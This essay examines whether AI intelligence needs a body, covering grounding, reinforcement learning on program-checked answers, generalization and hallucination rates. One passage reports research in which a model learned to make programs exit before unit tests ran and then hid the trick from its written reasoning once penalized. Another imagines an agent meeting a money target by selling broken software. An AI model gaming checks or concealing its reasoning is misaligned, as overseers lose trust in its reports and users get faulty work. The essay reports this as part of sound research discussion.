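If a penalty in a test can teach a model caution, other things a body provides may also have digital substitutes. Ma and Narayanan (2026) argue that they do in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, where they use "embodiment" to mean presence in the physical world.

They define intelligence as having four properties and ask what each requires:

- Prediction needs neither grounding nor a body, since language models predict text very well without them.
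- Motivation needs some states to count as better than others, and that ranking has to come from outside the symbols.
- Understanding causes needs an environment that responds to actions according to consistent rules.
- Learning from experience needs a way to tell good outcomes from bad and a way to reach more of the good ones.

None of these requires the environment to be physical. For example, programs have learned by trial and error to play chess and Go better than any person. Ma and Narayanan imagine a language model that runs on a server, writes and executes code, keeps notes in files and browses the internet. A person asks it to earn a set amount of money by a deadline. It sells code fixes and small programs, compares how much each kind of work earns and does more of whatever pays best. The person transfers money and gets past websites that block bots, but contributes no ideas.

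The part about causes is partly convincing. Running code is a full intervention, because an agent can change one line, leave everything else alone and see what happens. It can also restore the original state exactly and try again, which is seldom possible with physical things like a glass or a greenhouse. But Ma and Narayanan go too far when they argue that a program can't generalize beyond its training without interaction. Butkus and Kriegeskorte's transformer learned to answer new counterfactual questions just by predicting text. And the models that Chen and colleagues tested often failed to choose the right experiments, even though they could interact with a system.

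Their idea of grounding is also rather broad, since they count human ratings of a model's answers as grounded feedback. A rating is only one person's opinion, and a rater who doesn't know Kalai's birthday may well prefer a confident date to an admission of ignorance. Feedback has to be reliable as well as external, or it trains the model to please raters.

The larger difficulty is that an agent can be intelligent by their definition without being robust. Their imaginary agent could have all four properties and still give a different answer when someone rewords a question. It could also meet its target by selling software that doesn't work, since the money it earns doesn't show whether its customers were right to pay.

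Supporters of embodied cognition, the view that thinking depends on having a body, can reply that much of what people know, such as how firmly to grip an egg, comes from handling things and is hard to express in symbols. Ma and Narayanan answer that digital samples can capture continuous signals, that human senses have limited resolution anyway, and that images and sound can add what text lacks. This is a good answer to a worry about recording the signal, but it doesn't address what someone learns by producing the signal, by squeezing a little harder and feeling the shell begin to give.

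Ma and Narayanan concede that a body may be the only practical way to acquire physical intuition, and that artificial intelligence will probably arise first in embodied systems. They still argue that intelligence doesn't require physical intuition, because an agent can master a digital environment without it. They may be right, but people ask chatbots about physical things such as ladders and recipes, so the concession matters more for reliability than for their definition of intelligence.

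Another version of the reply is that mistakes have consequences for a system with a body. Some theories trace rational thought to the need to stay alive, but Ma and Narayanan respond that survival is just one very demanding goal among many. Kalai and colleagues observe that people learn to express uncertainty outside school, where making up birthdays soon leads to embarrassment. A test that deducts points for errors reproduces some of this without a body, but daily life also penalizes mistakes that nobody thought to test for.

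### Training on results that a program can check

Developers already use digital feedback on a large scale. The model receives a problem and writes several attempts, a program marks each one, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. In a common version, the weight given to each attempt is

its reward − the average reward of the group

If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so training strengthens the two successes with a weight of 0.75 each and weakens the six failures with a weight of −0.25 each. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

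For code, the marking program often runs unit tests. A test of a sorting function might supply 3, 1, 2 and expect 1, 2, 3. The result records what happened when the model's code ran, so it is first-order data. But the test checks only one case, so a function that always returns 1, 2, 3 would pass it.

Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs, allows a much stricter check. The user writes a theorem and its proof in formal notation, and a small core program confirms that every step follows from the rules. A Lean proof that the sum of two even numbers is always even covers every pair, while a unit test can try only a few. But Lean can't confirm that the formal statement is what the user meant. It defines division by zero as zero, for instance, so someone who forgets to exclude zero may prove something they didn't intend.

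In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton propose extending this approach far beyond code and mathematics. They argue that imitating people is reaching its limits, and that agents should learn mainly from long streams of their own experience, digital or physical. Rewards should come from the results of an action rather than an expert's opinion of it beforehand. A health assistant, for example, could learn from a user's heart rate and sleep. To show what is already possible, they cite Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

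AlphaProof gets much more reliable feedback than the health assistant would. Lean checks a proof almost at once and is practically never wrong, while a user who follows the assistant's advice may sleep better only because a noisy neighbour moved out. The assistant would need many users or carefully varied advice to separate the effect of its advice from such confounders. Silver and Sutton's essay proposes a research programme and doesn't measure whether agents trained this way give more consistent answers.

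### Whether the benefits spread

Some benefits of training on problems graded by a program extend to other problems. Kalai and colleagues describe asking DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". It answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, probably in part because it receives the word as the pieces D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek-R1, a related model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, correctly counts one by spelling out the word, even though it receives the letters no more directly.

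In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan and colleagues examined more than 20 models tuned for reasoning and found that, for most of those that did well in mathematics, the gains did not extend to other subjects. They then trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone, using either reinforcement learning on the answers or imitation of worked solutions. Reinforcement learning generalized well to other kinds of task, whereas imitation often damaged other skills. This is encouraging for training on checked results, but it concerns accuracy, not consistency when someone rewords a question.

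The record is worse for factual honesty. OpenAI reported in 2025 that its reasoning model o3 had a hallucination rate of 33% on questions about public figures, compared with 16% for the earlier o1. o3 also gave more right answers, because it made more claims overall. OpenAI did not isolate the cause, and both models are now old. More recent models showed a similar weakness on Leban and colleagues' causal problems, often failing to decline unanswerable questions. Training on problems that always have an answer does little to teach a model when to decline.

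Models can also learn to pass a check without doing the task. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes a model that, during training on coding tasks, learned to make a program exit before the tests had run, which the system recorded as a pass. The model often mentioned such tricks in its written reasoning. When the researchers penalized it for mentioning them, it kept cheating but stopped writing about it.

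This is a spurious correlation like those that mislead image classifiers. Code that passes the tests is usually correct, just as an object with elephant skin is usually an elephant, and training reinforces whatever predicts the reward. Varied checks help in both cases. A checker that draws a new list of numbers each time would catch the function that always returns 1, 2, 3. By contrast, the robot model RIPT-VLA was trained by trial and error only in standard scenes and became no more robust.

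Prose is harder to check. Several of the benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined use a language model as the judge, and the researchers warn that it may accept a wrong answer that sounds right. Even a detailed list of criteria can miss fabricated information. In a test of legal work, Artificial Analysis therefore compares each document with its sources and gives no credit to a document that contains a serious fabrication, even if it meets every criterion.

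### What such checks can't reach

Some errors can't be detected from the question and answer alone. Kalai and colleagues give the example of someone who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. The answer may be entirely accurate about mobile phones. A good assistant would ask which kind they meant, but a test with a single correct answer gives no credit for asking.

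The car wash question is a borderline case. A program can easily mark "drive" as correct, but only because a person has worked out the answer and written it down. A simulator could find the answer on its own if its designer thought to include the car. The car would still be at home after its owner had walked to the car wash. Either way, the checks cover only the situations that somebody anticipated, and the complaint about language models is that they fail in the others.

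Better scoring also can't supply a missing fact. It can teach a model to decline to count steaming mugs in a picture it can't read reliably, but the model has to read pictures more accurately to get the number right. Misread pictures caused most of the errors that Kelly and colleagues found. Similarly, better scoring can't tell a model whether a particular shelf will hold a row of books or whether a new drug works, because nobody can look up the answer until someone has tested the shelf or run the trial.

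Most of these cases require only a measurement, which a thermometer or a clinical trial can provide and a language model can read as text. The case for a body is stronger when which measurement is useful next depends on the last result, as when someone lifts an opaque container, feels something shift and tilts it to find out what. A person or a remotely operated arm could do this for the model, but each exchange takes time, and whoever lifts the container has to notice the shift and think it worth reporting.
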